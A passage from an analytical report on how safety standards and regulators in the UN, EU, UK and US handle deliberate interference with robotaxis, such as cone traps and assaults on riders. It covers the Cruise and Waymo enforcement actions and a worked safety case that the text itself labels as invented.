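| A sticker on a vehicle makes the software see an empty road | Medium, because the attacker must get close | High | Adversarial training, physical robustness |

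Pavlitska and colleagues rated the impact of the sticker high because it could cause a crash. None of their threats involves a taped stop sign, but one, a crafted object in the scene, is similar. They also cite a 2023 study by Ghosh and colleagues that applied threat analysis to altered traffic signs.

The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, with no incident data or expert panel behind them. Some are open to question. An attacker may find it hard to get manipulated images into a company's training data if the company collects its own images. The need for physical access is also a weak reason to rate an attack only medium, because anyone can reach a street sign and the difficult part is finding a pattern that works.

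The results are still useful for comparing the two methods. Software that accepts impossible objects, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, got a relatively low rating as a safety problem but a higher one as a security problem, because such objects rarely occur by accident but an attacker can create one. A manufacturer that ran only the hazard analysis might give that weakness low priority.

### Why exposure and feasibility don't add up

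Merging the two analyses by treating feasibility as a kind of exposure would be a mistake, because an object can be rare on the road and still be easy for an attacker to supply. Pushing a wardrobe into the street, for example, takes no special skill. Pavlitska and colleagues come close to this mistake in their threat analysis, where they rate the feasibility of showing the car an unfamiliar object as medium and give "rare input" as the reason.

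Exposure describes how much of their time cars spend in a situation. Suppose a fleet passes 10,000 stop signs a day, and someone tapes a sign that the cars pass 300 times a day. Exposure to taped signs rises from zero to 3%, then returns to zero when a road crew removes the tape. Feasibility, which describes how easy the attack is, stays the same throughout. If the manufacturer then improves the software, feasibility falls even though exposure is already zero. Neither rating measures how many people want to carry out an attack.

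Engineers can work out an ASIL by adding the class numbers, and the stop sign gets 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B, 7 means A, and anything lower means QM. This works because the classes behave roughly like logarithms. A car spends about ten times as long in a typical E4 situation as in a typical E3 one, so the same fault would cause harm about ten times as often, and engineers have to make the fault correspondingly rarer.

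Moving from medium to high feasibility means that an attacker needs less time or skill, not that ten times as many people will attack. If engineers used feasibility in place of exposure, an easy attack that nobody wants to carry out would get the same ASIL as an equally easy one that thousands of people are copying. Averaging feasibility and exposure would not fix this. An attack that is easy but has never happened would be rated a medium risk, which is too high until somebody publishes a video of it and too low once others start copying it.

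Pavlitska and colleagues' method keeps the two ratings separate and compares the resulting goals, so a manufacturer could apply the stricter one. According to BSI, a new ISO/SAE specification on cybersecurity assurance levels and "targeted attack feasibility" was awaiting approval in late 2026.

### A cone on the bonnet

Most of the standards are less useful when somebody stops a robotaxi by putting a cone on its bonnet. ISO 26262 doesn't apply because nothing has failed, and ISO/PAS 8800 has little bearing because the software has correctly detected an obstacle.

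ISO 21448 could cover deliberate interference because it includes foreseeable misuse "by other road participants". In 2023, protesters in San Francisco disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, so no manufacturer can now call that tactic unforeseeable. But because the person placing the cone acts on purpose, a manufacturer could call it feature abuse and exclude it. Even if the standard covers the tactic, a stationary car that hurts nobody may not count as dangerous.

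UL 4600 clearly covers the cone, which is foreseeable abuse. ISO/TS 5083 probably applies too, because a car that can't continue needs a safe way to stop. Cybersecurity engineers could argue that ISO/SAE 21434 also applies, because it protects availability, its definition of cybersecurity covers vehicle functions as well as components, and the cone makes the driving function unavailable. But by that reasoning, a shopping trolley left in the road would also be a cyber-attack. The argument is even weaker under UN Regulation 155, which requires a cyber threat to electrical or electronic components.

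### An assault on a rider

When attackers smashed Sherman Watson's windscreen in San Francisco, the software detected the men and kept the car still, as designed. They used a club, so a threat analysis has no electronic weakness to rate. An engineer could still use ISO 21448 to ask whether a rule against moving while people stand close to the car is an insufficient specification, but would then have to explain why the standard doesn't exclude the attack as a deliberate action.

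The ISO standard more clearly covers help from remote staff, when that help can affect the car's decisions and lead to danger. A manufacturer could therefore analyse a policy that forbids its staff to move a car while somebody is nearby, even if the analysis excludes the attackers themselves.

The second edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), adds a requirement that occupants have an "unconditional on demand and safe" way out of the car. This is sensible protection in a fire or after a crash, but the conditions can conflict during an assault. The car may open the door whenever the rider asks, but getting out isn't safe while two men with a club are standing beside it. The rider then needs the car to drive away, which the exit requirement doesn't cover.

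### What no standard clearly assigns

Several standards could cover the taped sign, so engineers working on one may assume that colleagues working on another have dealt with it. Hardly any standard except UL 4600 covers the cone or the assault. In both of those cases the car does what its designers intended, and the danger grows the longer someone keeps it from leaving. None of the six standards or UN Regulation 155 clearly makes anyone responsible for deciding how long a passenger may be held before the car or its staff must respond differently.

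The documents also do not cover deliberate attempts to overwhelm the remote staff. UN Regulation 155 covers attacks that disable the servers behind a fleet, but its list of threats does not include people trapping enough cars to overload the staff while the servers work normally. ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover the servers or the staff. ISO 21448 covers remote assistance but excludes deliberate actions, so a manufacturer need only plan for accidental surges in requests, such as those after a power cut.

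No one is responsible for estimating how many attacks will happen. Hazard analysis counts situations and threat analysis rates the difficulty of an attack, but neither includes the number of people who want to interfere with robotaxis. UN Regulation 155 does require manufacturers to monitor for new attacks and keep their risk assessments up to date, so a video of a new attack should lead to a new assessment. For attacks with cones, this applies only if the authority accepts that a cone is a cyber threat.

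### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the standards can answer that no single standard has to cover everything. The ISO standards divide the work among specialists, and UL 4600 requires the manufacturer to combine the results in one argument. According to GlobalSpec, a safety case can include what the manufacturer has achieved by following other standards. It also has to cover services, infrastructure and support processes that affect safety, which would include remote staff. UL calls its lists of prompts non-exhaustive and expects engineers to add whatever else is relevant. On this view, the safety case is incomplete until somebody has dealt with the taped sign, whether it falls under ISO 21448 or ISO/SAE 21434.

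This reply largely answers the complaint that no standard covers interference. A manufacturer can't defend a safety case that ignores cones by pointing out that ISO 26262 doesn't cover them, and an assessor can reject such a case as incomplete.

The reply is weaker on what counts as a good enough answer. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark for safety. A manufacturer could write that a passenger may remain trapped for an hour, provide evidence that this seldom happens and argue that the risk is reasonable. An assessor could find the argument complete, even if most passengers would find the risk unacceptable. UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

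Outsiders would also struggle to find out whether a manufacturer's safety case addresses deliberate interference. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while experts on the development team assess its technical substance. The assessor's report states how far the manufacturer has met the standard but does not include the contents of the safety case, which the manufacturer doesn't have to show to the public or any third party.

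Manufacturers can also choose whether to follow the standards, unless a law or regulator requires it. ISO (2021) describes ISO/SAE 21434 as not legally mandatory, though regulation and industry expectations are making it hard to avoid. UN Regulation 155 is compulsory in countries that apply it, but it covers only cyber security. UN Regulation 185, on automated driving, covers the rest of the car's behaviour. A safety case that identifies the cone as a risk and accepts it therefore protects passengers only if someone outside the company can read it and has the power to reject it.

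## Who decides, and how permission is withdrawn

If a manufacturer's safety case identified the cone attack and accepted the risk, a public authority in the European Union would have to judge that argument before the cars went on sale. In most of the United States, nobody outside the company would have to read it. The legal routes to deployment also differ in whether the safety case must address interference and what can end permission once the cars are carrying passengers.

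### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26) share a technical core but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, explains that UN Regulations bind the countries that apply them, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU, which also accept one another's approvals. A GTR is a template that the United States, China and Canada can each copy into national law, adapt or decline to use.

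Regulation 185 has not yet taken effect, so no authority can approve a car under it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month after the vote. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, which started a six-month period for objections. Unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object by the end of January 2027, the regulation will then take effect, except in countries that have objected or have chosen not to apply it yet.

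Both texts require a safety case, an audited safety management system and monitoring after launch. The draft GTR also required a car to drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". A proposal for the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would leave the manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies that standard. The manufacturer could compare the car with a reference driver or with a description of how such a driver behaves, and the guidance would not presume either approach to be better.

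The choice of approach could decide whether a car's response to cones is judged acceptable. Crash data from human drivers would show no problem, because cones don't trap human drivers. A list of what a competent driver does would include getting out to move the cones or finding a way round them, and a car that does neither would fail that test. The proposal calls for manufacturers to select and interpret their data on human drivers appropriately, so an authority could still object to a comparison that leaves the problem out.

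Under Regulation 185, the authority that grants the approval reads the safety case. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities would also apply to those that only receive an approval from abroad. The United Kingdom's representative said they would not, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Review by one competent authority is therefore enough for every country that applies the regulation. That works for brakes, which behave the same way in every country, but interference varies from city to city. An authority in a country where nobody harasses robotaxis may not think to ask about it.

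The draft GTR also called for an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a manufacturers' association, complained that the draft did not settle whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if something goes wrong after they approve a safety case. The Alliance wants companies to be able to use their own staff, provided those staff are organisationally separate. UL 4600 already allows this and has the same weakness.

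The requirements on interference that Inside Global Tech lists are cyber security and safeguards against foreseeable misuse, including disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. These cover hackers and meddling passengers. Placing traffic cones on cars to stop them falls under the more general duty to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" situations, because the tactic has been foreseeable since 2023.

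One provision of the draft would require a car to stay where it was after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it to move. The Alliance objected that emergency response times vary widely across the United States. An attacker could also use the rule to keep a car in place, with its passenger inside, by bumping into it on purpose.

Authorities would learn of attacks after launch mainly from the manufacturers' reports. The draft's thresholds for a reportable event included an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow. The Alliance considers both too broad, because a trivial knock can break a sensor and disable a car. That breadth would be useful for tracking interference, since a vandal who smashes a sensor would trigger a report. But holding a car for ten minutes without damaging it would meet neither threshold.

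The working group has also been revising its guidance on cyber incidents. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal would have manufacturers report any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant control unit, whereas the earlier wording covered only compromised units. The proposal would also drop a separate entry for manipulation of the driving system's control channel. Authorities might learn of attacks on electronics sooner, but the cones in Denver would still fall outside the category, as they probably do under UN Regulation 155.

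China has written its own binding standard, GB 44721. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it was published on 30 July 2026 and will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules follow the draft global technical regulation (GTR) but add more detailed provisions.

### The European Union's own regulation

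*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set up an approval procedure for fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves, so EU manufacturers did not have to wait for the UN. The Commission has since amended it, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. Approval authorities, or technical services working for them, assess the manufacturer's evidence.

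The original text defines unreasonable risk as overall risk that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". That is close to requiring a positive risk balance, whereas most standards refer to current social values. A robotaxi that anyone can trap might pass if it crashes far less often than a human-driven taxi.

The Commission's definition of operational safety includes the absence of unreasonable risk from "reasonably foreseeable misuse/errors by the vehicle occupants and other road users" and, unlike ISO 21448, does not exclude deliberate actions. An authority could therefore ask what the car does when a pedestrian puts a cone on it. But to refuse approval because of the answer, it would have to argue that trapped cars make the whole service riskier than an ordinary taxi.

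On tampering, the Commission's application form asks manufacturers to describe their "protection against simple unauthorised activation/operation". That wording suits someone who presses a button they shouldn't, such as a passenger trying to switch the system off, but it poorly describes someone who stands in front of the car without touching the controls.

The 2022 text also limits what remote staff can do for a trapped passenger. A remote operator "shall not drive the fully automated vehicle". Once the car has stopped after its fallback manoeuvre, the operator can ask it to move to a better place nearby, if that is safe, but at no more than 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace that an attacker could match. Koopman would like crisis specialists to have full control of the car, which would require a different legal role.

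Approval applies to a type of vehicle, and member states keep the right to regulate how fully automated vehicles operate in traffic. A state worried about slow police or overloaded remote staff could therefore restrict the service without reopening the approval. This division of authority makes sense for interference, because whether a trapped passenger gets help depends as much on where the car operates as on the car itself.

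### Britain's authorisations and permits

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also treats the vehicle and the service separately. Ministers can authorise a vehicle that can drive itself safely and legally, judged against principles that aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. A company must answer for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys on which no one in the car has that responsibility. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

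In June 2025 the government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027 and to let small commercial pilots start from spring 2026. The pilots rely on the Act's permits for automated passenger services, which can last up to five years. A permit for a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing body, which in London is Transport for London. A body that knows where passengers get into trouble at night can therefore refuse a service before its first ride. Like the UN rules, the test of a careful and competent driver doesn't settle whether a driver who cannot get past two cones is competent, so ministers have to decide.

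### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars. Federal safety standards cover things like brakes but don't explicitly address fully driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). A robotaxi built on an ordinary car that meets those standards needs no federal approval for its driving software, so no federal official has to read a safety case before launch.

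A manufacturer does need federal permission if its car doesn't meet a federal standard, for example because it has no brake pedal. *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes how NHTSA now exempts such cars. The agency grants the exemption once but sets the operating conditions in a separate authorisation, which it can change as the technology improves or safety problems arise. This would work well for interference, because the agency could add a condition in response to a new attack. But it has no equivalent authorisation to amend for cars that already meet the standards, such as Waymo's, which have steering wheels and pedals.

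In 2026 NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It is instead replacing its 2017 voluntary guidance and will release drafts chapter by chapter, according to its *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*. GlobalAutoRegs lists fifteen possible chapters, including one on the safety case. None of their titles mentions security, misuse or attacks, although the 2017 guidance had a section on cyber security. A chapter on remote assistance could still cover attacks on passengers if commenters ask for it.

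Congress could change the system. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026 to expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), covered new safety requirements for automated vehicles and the security of connected ones. The powers the bill would leave to the states matter at least as much to someone worried about interference, because a state agency, not NHTSA, took Cruise's driverless cars off the road in 2023 and Waymo's off the motorways in 2026.

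That agency is California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues separate permits for driverless testing and for deployment. A second state agency licenses companies to carry passengers. The DMV can refuse an application, which makes it the nearest American equivalent to an approval authority, although its rules depend partly on companies certifying their own compliance. Since 2018, for example, manufacturers have had to certify that their cars meet industry standards for resisting cyber-attacks. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that let it restrict part of a driverless service and let the police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026).

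| Route | Who judges the evidence before launch | Where interference comes in | What can end permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, not yet in force | One country's approval authority, for all that apply it | Foreseeable misuse and cyber security; cones as a foreseeable situation | Withdrawal of the approval |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority | Foreseeable misuse by other road users | Withdrawal of the approval, or a state's limits on the service |
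| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Ministers, and local licensing bodies for taxi-like pilots | The careful and competent driver test | Ministers vary, suspend or withdraw it |
| US federal law | Nobody, unless the car needs an exemption | Only if the weakness counts as a safety defect | A recall, if the remedy takes cars off the road |
| California | The DMV, relying partly on companies' certificates | Cyber-attacks, and rules on stopped cars | Suspension, or a restriction on part of the service |

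### Can a regulator judge a safety case?

The Alliance objects to requiring approval before launch. It told NHTSA that the agency has neither the statutory authority nor the technical infrastructure for it, and that "no jurisdiction currently possesses the technical capacity" to examine safety cases as deeply as the draft GTR envisaged. The draft set no deadline for decisions and provided no way to appeal, so a slow authority could keep a safer car off the road. The Alliance would accept a duty to document safety, which NHTSA could check through audits while concentrating on cars already in service.

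The Alliance is right about legal authority, at least at the federal level. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a GTR enters national law only through each country's own procedures, and that a country that decides against adopting it must tell the UN forum why. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. But the Alliance's point rests on current American statutes, which Congress can amend, and doesn't show that requiring approval before launch is a bad idea. California already requires it, and Waymo has built its largest services there.

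The claim about capacity is harder to assess. Type-approval countries can answer that they have already done some of this work, since EU authorities have had a procedure for assessing automated vehicles since 2022. They also share the burden, because one authority's decision serves many countries, and that authority can send the technical work to specialist testing bodies. Under the draft GTR, an authority could also run its own confirmatory tests instead of taking the documents on trust. The international carmakers' organisation OICA welcomed the drafts as a basis for certification, and the American motor vehicle administrators' association, AAMVA (2026), supported the focus on performance.

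Papers from regulators suggest that regulators have more to learn. In October 2026 the UK pointed out that Regulation 185 has some requirements with no provision for assessing them, and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Japan raised the problem that investigators may be unable to find out why a car acted as it did if one AI model does everything from perception to choosing the path. A new UN workshop began meeting that month so that authorities and industry could compare how they interpret the rules.

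The Alliance's alternative needs much the same expertise. An agency that can't judge an argument about trapped passengers before launch will also struggle to judge the company's explanation after someone gets hurt. Some questions about interference need little expertise. For example, an official can use a traffic cone and a stopwatch to find out how long a car stays stuck and how quickly the remote staff answer.

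Prior approval is much weaker against an attack that nobody has thought of. If somebody posted a new method after the authority approved a car, the approval would still stand. Under the 1958 Agreement, on which Regulation 185 rests, a country that finds cars departing from the approved type takes the matter to the authority that approved them, but a car that waits behind cones placed by a stranger still conforms to its type. A regulator's power to act after launch therefore matters more for attacks than the first approval does. California has used that power twice against large robotaxi fleets.

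### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and stopped. It then dragged her as it tried to pull over, because it had not detected that she was underneath. Pulling over is normally a sensible way to clear the lane after a crash.

On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It considered the cars unsafe for the public and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown it footage that ended before the dragging, and officials heard about the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the full recording over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

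Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted driverless service nationwide. It never restarted its robotaxi service in San Francisco, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the business in December 2024.

A suspension can end a company. The DMV needed the video to suspend Cruise, but it didn't need proof that Cruise's cars were worse than human drivers on average. Operators also hold most of the evidence of interference, so a regulator may never learn of an attack and can't act on it. Waymo would not give Sherman Watson the footage of the attack on his own ride.

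### Waymo and the motorways, November 2026

The DMV's action against Waymo was narrower. Waymo opened its motorway service to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars drove between the cones into closed motorway lanes in the Bay Area, Freedom Bunker reports. The company paused motorway rides, recalled its 3,871 cars in June, and resumed the rides in July with updated software.

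Even after the update, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

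On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on any motorway in the state. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones where people were present, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The public learned of the order six days later. Waymo then took its cars off motorways in its other markets too, except for tests with specialists behind the wheel. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that Waymo's service on city streets continued as normal.

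The ban has no end date. Waymo has to show the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions", with evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

According to Waymo, none of the incidents on Route 101 caused a collision or an injury. The DMV acted on a pattern of near misses, despite Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. This is an encouraging precedent for regulating the risk of attacks, because a regulator that can act on near misses does not have to wait until somebody drags a passenger out of a trapped car.

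The restriction might also make interference easier. Waymo could most easily satisfy the DMV by making every car more cautious near cones, and the trap in Denver depends on that caution. The DMV's published conditions don't require Waymo to show that its correction doesn't make the cars easier to trap.

### Two recalls, one without a fix

Waymo filed two safety recalls with NHTSA on 19 November. Each appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026).

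The recall followed incidents in which Waymos drove in closed motorway lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. At the end of November it was still working on the remedy and was keeping its cars off motorways in the meantime. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* notes that Waymo had dealt with an earlier recall, over flooded roads, in a similar way.

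The other recall concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026 an officer signalled a Waymo to stop at a junction, and it stopped at the line. Passing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September and finished on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should treat hand signals.

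A car that retains an officer's signal after losing sight of the officer is safer at a junction, but it may also be easier to fool. Somebody in a high-visibility jacket could wave it to a stop and walk off, leaving it stopped. Whether this would work depends on how long the car retains the signal and how it recognises an officer. A safety case could state both, and an assessor could test them.

Neither recall took a Waymo car off city streets. The manufacturer reports the defect and proposes the remedy, and NHTSA can investigate if the remedy fails. After Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 for passing stopped school buses, the violations continued, and most of those in NHTSA's files happened after Waymo said it had installed the correction, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA opened an inquiry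 in November 2026. By then, Waymo's June remedy for construction zones had also failed to keep its cars out of them. Both corrections proved inadequate within a year, although neither hazard involved deliberate interference.

Waymo can keep operating with the closed-lane defect unsolved because it can easily remove motorways from its operational design domain, and a car that stays off motorways can't enter a closed motorway lane. If NHTSA ever classed the cone trap as a defect, Waymo couldn't avoid it the same way, since people can put cones around a car on any street it serves. Waymo could shorten the time a car stays trapped, or pay staff to reach it faster, but only taking its cars off the streets altogether would be as complete an interim remedy as the motorway pause.

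## A worked safety case for one unsolved failure

An operator that wants to carry riders before it has solved the cone trap has to argue that the riders are safe enough anyway.

The operator in this example is invented, and so is every number not credited to a source. It runs 100 robotaxis in one city, roughly the size of Waymo's Denver fleet (more than 100, according to Cuthbertson). The cars carry riders at all hours on streets with speed limits up to 35 mph. When someone boxes a car in with cones, a parked vehicle or their own body, it stops and can't free itself.

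### The claim and its terms

The operator's top claim is that nobody faces an unreasonable risk when someone traps one of its cars with a rider aboard, as long as the service stays within its stated streets, hours and limits. This includes the rider and people outside the car, such as a patient in an ambulance stuck behind it. The operator does not claim that the car can escape.

A trapping starts once a person, or something a person has placed, has held the car still for a minute. It ends when the car drives off or the rider reaches safety. If it is unclear from the footage whether anyone meant to stop the car, the operator counts the stop as a trapping. A trapping counts as violent if someone tries to break into the car or hurt the rider.

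Five claims support the top one:

1. The harm that one trapping can cause is limited.
2. Help reaches the rider within a stated time.
3. One method cannot disable many cars at once.
4. The operator knows how often trappings happen.
5. The service shrinks automatically when the count passes a set limit.

Claims 1 to 3 limit how much harm can occur in one night, and claims 4 and 5 limit how many such nights the operator will tolerate. To set the second limit, the operator needs to estimate how often a trapping turns violent.

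### An invented calculation

Suppose people trap ten cars a month, about the pace of the man in Denver. Suppose also that half of the cars have a rider aboard, and that 2% of the trappings with a rider turn violent. That gives 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1 violent events a month, or one every ten months. If ten imitators each trapped ten cars a month, they would cause one violent event a month in total, even with no change to the cars.

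The operator can reduce the risk of violence by freeing cars faster. Suppose a trapping lasts ten minutes and violence is equally likely to begin in any minute. The chance that violence begins is then 0.2% per minute, so freeing the car after two minutes cuts the share of trappings that turn violent from 2% to 0.4%.

The operator can also narrow the service. Suppose 60 of the imitators' 100 trappings happen on a few streets at night, and the operator stops serving those streets at night. If half of the 60 move to wherever the cars still run, 70 trappings remain.

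| Invented case | Trappings a month | With a rider | Share violent | Violent events a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, ten-minute trappings | 10 | 5 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Ten imitators | 100 | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Ten imitators, release in five minutes | 100 | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Ten imitators, release in two minutes | 100 | 50 | 0.4% | 0.2 |
| Ten imitators, narrower service | 70 | 35 | 2% | 0.7 |
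| Ten imitators, narrower service and release in two minutes | 70 | 35 | 0.4% | 0.14 |

Faster release looks much better than narrower service only because of the assumption that violence builds up evenly. Some people walk up to a car already intending to smash it. If half of the violence starts immediately, a two-minute release leaves 0.6 violent events a month instead of 0.2, hardly better than narrowing the service. The operator should check its recordings to see when violence usually starts before it spends money on faster release.

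To set a limit, somebody first has to decide how many violent events are tolerable. Suppose the answer is one every four months, or 0.25 a month. If 2% of trappings with a rider aboard turn violent, that allows 12.5 such trappings a month, so the limit could be 12 in any 30 days. A normal month has five. If trappings were independent, a month would reach 12 by chance about once in 180 months, so false alarms would be rare. Ten imitators would reach the limit in about a week. By then, there would be about a one in five chance that at least one of the 12 riders had already met violence.

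The 2% share of trappings that turn violent is the weakest number here. By the rule of three, which also applies to crash-free miles, thirty trappings without violence rule out only shares above 10%. At 10%, the service could tolerate only two or three trappings a month with a rider aboard, and it already has five. Showing that the share is below 2% would take 150 such trappings without violence, or two and a half years at the present rate. An operator that can't wait that long has to assume 10%. It would then need to start with a smaller service or free its cars within two minutes, which would cut the share to 2% if violence builds up evenly over time.

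### Harm from one event

The first claim has to be narrow to be believable. The operator might claim that for ten minutes, two people without fire or firearms can't seriously injure a rider who stays inside, and that a rider who wants to get out can.

Testers would support this by attacking the doors and windows of a production car with bats, hammers and stones, and timing how long each pane lasts, including panes already cracked by earlier blows. Evidence from real attacks is thin and comes mainly from two in San Francisco, which lasted six and ten minutes.

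The operator also needs to test whether people who have never seen its safety video can get out of the car. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) describes a video that told riders to press an emergency door-release button, while a sign on the door told them to pull the handle twice. A frightened rider may remember only one of these methods, so both should work.

This claim fails for fire, because glass that passed every test would not have protected a rider in the Waymo that a crowd burned in Chinatown. The operator therefore has to exclude crowds and fire from the claim and keep its cars away from large gatherings. Nobody can still rule out an attack by one person with petrol on a quiet street, so that belongs on the list of risks that someone formally accepts.

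People outside the car need protection too. *When Stopping Fails* recommends that cars stop where they won't block lanes or ramps, but a car that someone has boxed in can't choose where it stops. The operator can keep boxed-in cars from blocking fire station doors and hospital emergency entrances by never routing cars past them, which adds a few short detours.

### Help within a stated time

Help can be a voice, a remote assistant who can guide the car, or a person standing next to it, and each needs its own time limit. The hypothetical operator promises a voice within 20 seconds, remote guidance within a minute and a trained crew within ten minutes, in 95% of cases where a car is trapped.

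The nearest public comparison is the passenger safety plan in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), which Waymo filed with the California agency that licenses it to carry passengers. Waymo reports that it typically answers riders' calls and chats within 60 seconds. Its staff can call 911, warn through the car's outside speakers that the authorities are coming, send a roadside crew and order the rider another car.

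"Typically" sets no upper limit, and answering a call doesn't free anyone. Waymo's staff were on the phone throughout the six-minute attack. According to the plan, staff can also move a car, but only in very limited circumstances, such as getting it off a motorway lane, and only very slowly over a very short distance. This might be enough to back a car away from cones once the person who placed them has left, which the operator could check on a test track.

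A feature listed in a plan may also fail during an attack. Waymo's January 2026 plan lists a button that lets riders sound the horn, but Sherman Watson, whose car two men attacked that May, said he couldn't sound it. The invented operator's drills should therefore test every feature while someone leans on the bonnet.

The drills also have to continue until the rider is on the way again. In 2021, a Waymo carrying a passenger got stuck among cones in Arizona after a remote worker gave it improper guidance. KESQ's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* (2021) reports that the car stayed where it was after a construction crew removed a cone, then drove off a few minutes later while a worker was telling the passenger that help was coming. It moved again as the roadside driver walked up to it. This response would have passed a drill that ended when the roadside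 crew arrived.

The operator has the least control over the police. Its logs can show when staff called them but not when officers will come. It could ask the police for their arrival times by district and hour, and pay for its own crews wherever those times are too long. If neither the police nor the crews can reach a district within ten minutes at 3 a.m., the claim doesn't hold there at that hour, and the service has to close.

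### Many cars at once

Read literally, the third claim is false, because a cone that stops one of the cars will stop all of them. *When Stopping Fails* lists a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach, clustered in the traffic lanes and unable to clear the road.

The operator can defend the claim that one person can trap only a limited number of cars. When a car reports that it is trapped, the dispatch system closes that street to the rest of the fleet, as Waymo describes doing for unplanned road closures. The operator also refuses bookings that would bring more than three cars to the same block, because somebody with a few phones could otherwise order cars into a trap.

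Closing streets does not help when ten people each trap a car on a different street, so the operator reserves ten remote assistants, each of whom can stay with one rider until the trapping ends. If people trap ten occupied cars at once, the rest of the fleet finishes its current rides and takes no new ones. An eleventh rider trapped before those rides end would have to wait for an assistant.

The evidence would come from an exercise in which the operator hires twenty people to try to immobilize its cars with cones, puts employees in the cars as riders and doesn't tell the remote staff the date. The operator then counts how many cars the testers immobilized and measures how long each rider waited to hear from the remote staff. Staff who know the date will be unusually ready, so an announced exercise would be much weaker evidence.

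### Counting the events

To support the fourth claim, the operator lists every stop longer than a minute that traffic or a signal doesn't explain. Reviewers watch footage of each stop and compare the list with riders' complaints and police reports. Waymo already records each contact with rider support as a case and sorts the cases by type of problem, so adding a category for trapped cars should be easy.

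The operator counts trappings per month, not per mile. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, which record past harm, from leading indicators, which may give earlier warning. Violent events are a lagging indicator, and at one every ten months they are nearly useless as a warning. Even counting only occupied cars, trappings happen fifty times as often. A video showing a new way to stop the cars can give an even earlier warning, so the operator should review its limit within days of seeing one.

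The operator has a conflict of interest in making this claim, because every trapping it counts brings it closer to closing part of its service. A tired reviewer can easily decide that a man with his hand on the bonnet was crossing the road. Counting doubtful stops as trappings reduces the temptation to undercount, and having an outsider watch a random sample of the stops that reviewers dismissed can reduce it further. If the outsider finds that reviewers missed one trapping in four, the operator should lower its limit from 12 to 9.

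### A service that shrinks by itself

For the fifth claim, the operator decides in advance what it will do at each count.

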